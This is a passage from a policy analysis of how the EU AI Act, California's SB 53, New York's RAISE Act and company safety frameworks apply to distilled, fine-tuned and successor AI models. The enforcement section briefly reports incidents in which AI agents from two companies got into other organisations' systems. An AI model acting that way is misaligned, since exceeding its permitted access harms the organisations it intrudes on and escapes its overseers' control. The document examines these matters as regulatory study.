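A model can also come under the stricter rules, regardless of computing power, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk. An unusually strong distilled model would be covered this way, but someone would first have to test how strong it was.

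No company would have a clear duty under the Act to test what distillation changed in DeepSeek's six distilled R1 models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning models from Alibaba and Meta. This almost certainly took far less than a third of the computing power used to train the originals, so DeepSeek wouldn't normally become the provider of the modified models. Alibaba and Meta had no part in the modification.

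### EU enforcement in 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

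The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that requests about safety, security and copyright went to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after incidents in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The Code exempts similarly safe models from external evaluation, among other duties, so a company that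 has used the exemption should expect to defend it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

Providers have more time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The later deadline applies to GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, which many customers have fine-tuned.

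### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card.

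The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments required by their own frameworks, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. If a developer's framework allows it to rely on another model's results, it can also rely on them in the report.

California's law counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A successor built on a frontier model's weights is therefore a frontier model too. A smaller sibling with its own training run has its own total. If a flagship took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its sibling took 3 × 10²⁵, California requires a report only for the flagship, but both exceed the EU's threshold.

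SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. On the most natural reading, the computing power used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, so most distilled models would be exempt. It is less clear whether a developer has to count the computing power used to generate the student's training data, a question the EU has answered in writing.

The law's biggest gap is that it doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. This allows for different kinds of models, but it also lets each company set its own threshold. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a published threshold has some force.

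A customer who fine-tunes a frontier model doesn't normally become a frontier developer, because the law applies that term only to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, the threshold amount of computing power.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derived models more directly. Its category of "covered model derivatives" included copies of a large model and versions fine-tuned with limited computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

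### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. Above that threshold, a company could not avoid the law by selling only a small distilled version of its flagship.

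Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027. The distillation clause matters most for derived models because, under California's definition alone, a distilled model counts only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and few student models would come close. Replacing the 2025 definition with California's would make the two states' rules more consistent but would remove the only provision in either that names distillation.

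Federal law could override both states' laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

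### What triggers a new assessment under company frameworks

Because SB 53 leaves so much to developers, their own triggers for testing matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the framework versions in use in November 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September.

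OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the earlier assessment no longer fits. Distilled models and incremental updates are included if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. That last rule is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to notice the increase before the rule requires an assessment.

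Anthropic's framework requires a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. The triggers are a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. A small model would rarely meet either trigger, so Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5 went beyond this minimum.

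Google DeepMind's framework calls for an assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company uses nearly the same words in its model cards for Flash models to explain why it relied on another model's results.

None of these triggers applies to each model a customer fine-tunes. OpenAI's comes closest, since it covers the decision to offer fine-tuning.

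Companies revise these frameworks often. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.7 Flash under an April 2026 version, and Anthropic issued a new policy in February 2026 that gives a larger role to regular risk reports. The 2025 triggers are therefore a guide to how the companies have approached derived models, and customers relying on one should check the latest text.

### Are the lighter duties justified?

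The best argument for lighter duties is that testing capacity is scarce. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, about four weeks, for most evaluations. Google's latest Flash models came out less than four weeks apart. If every release needed a complete set of outside tests, evaluators would still be testing one model when the next came out.

The number of models is growing too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The Commission acknowledges that the field of outside evaluators is still developing. Evaluators have less time for a new flagship if they must also test models much weaker than ones they have already tested.

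The case against imposing a provider's duties is even stronger for customers. Giving those duties to everyone who tunes a model would produce a lot of paperwork, mostly from companies with no expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The argument against lighter duties is that they remove independent checks from models that many people use. The developer chooses the reference model, runs the benchmarks and decides which increases are minor. For example, an outside evaluator might have noticed that gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger model in its family in simulated attacks, but the Code doesn't require outside evaluation if the developer has concluded that a model is similarly safe. The compute thresholds exempt other models from any comparison, including distilled models that are strong for their size and customers' models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

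On balance, the exemption from outside evaluation is reasonable for dangerous capabilities when the developer has compared the models in the relevant domain and the new one is clearly weaker. The exemption from publishing a summary is harder to defend. The developer must already give the AI Office its reasons in writing, so a public version would take little extra work, and it would let outsiders check the choice of reference model. For models that customers fine-tune, requiring the fine-tuning service to report safety scores before and after tuning would be more suitable than imposing the full duties of a provider.

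The table shows how the rules would usually apply to four kinds of derived model. The entries for company frameworks refer to the 2025 versions.

| Derived model | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sibling with its own training run | Own documentation; systemic-risk duties normally above 10²⁵ FLOP, lighter if similarly safe | Report only if its own training passes 10²⁶ | 2025 bill: above 10²⁶ and $100 million. California's definition: above 10²⁶ | Full assessment mainly if it is a new frontier model or much more capable |
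| Successor | Same model if the developer trained the old one further; new model if it started again | Report if it is a new frontier model or "substantially modified" | 2025 bill: covered if it meets the thresholds. California's definition: as in California | Full assessment if capability has risen enough |
| Distilled model | Teacher's training doesn't count, but generating private training data does | Not mentioned; probably exempt below 10²⁶ | 2025 bill: covered above $5 million. California's definition: only above 10²⁶ | OpenAI names distilled models, if capability rises unexpectedly |
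| Customer's fine-tuned model | Customer normally becomes the provider only above one third of the original compute; unsettled for APIs | Customer normally exempt | Customer normally exempt under either definition | No assessment of each model; OpenAI considers the decision to offer fine-tuning |
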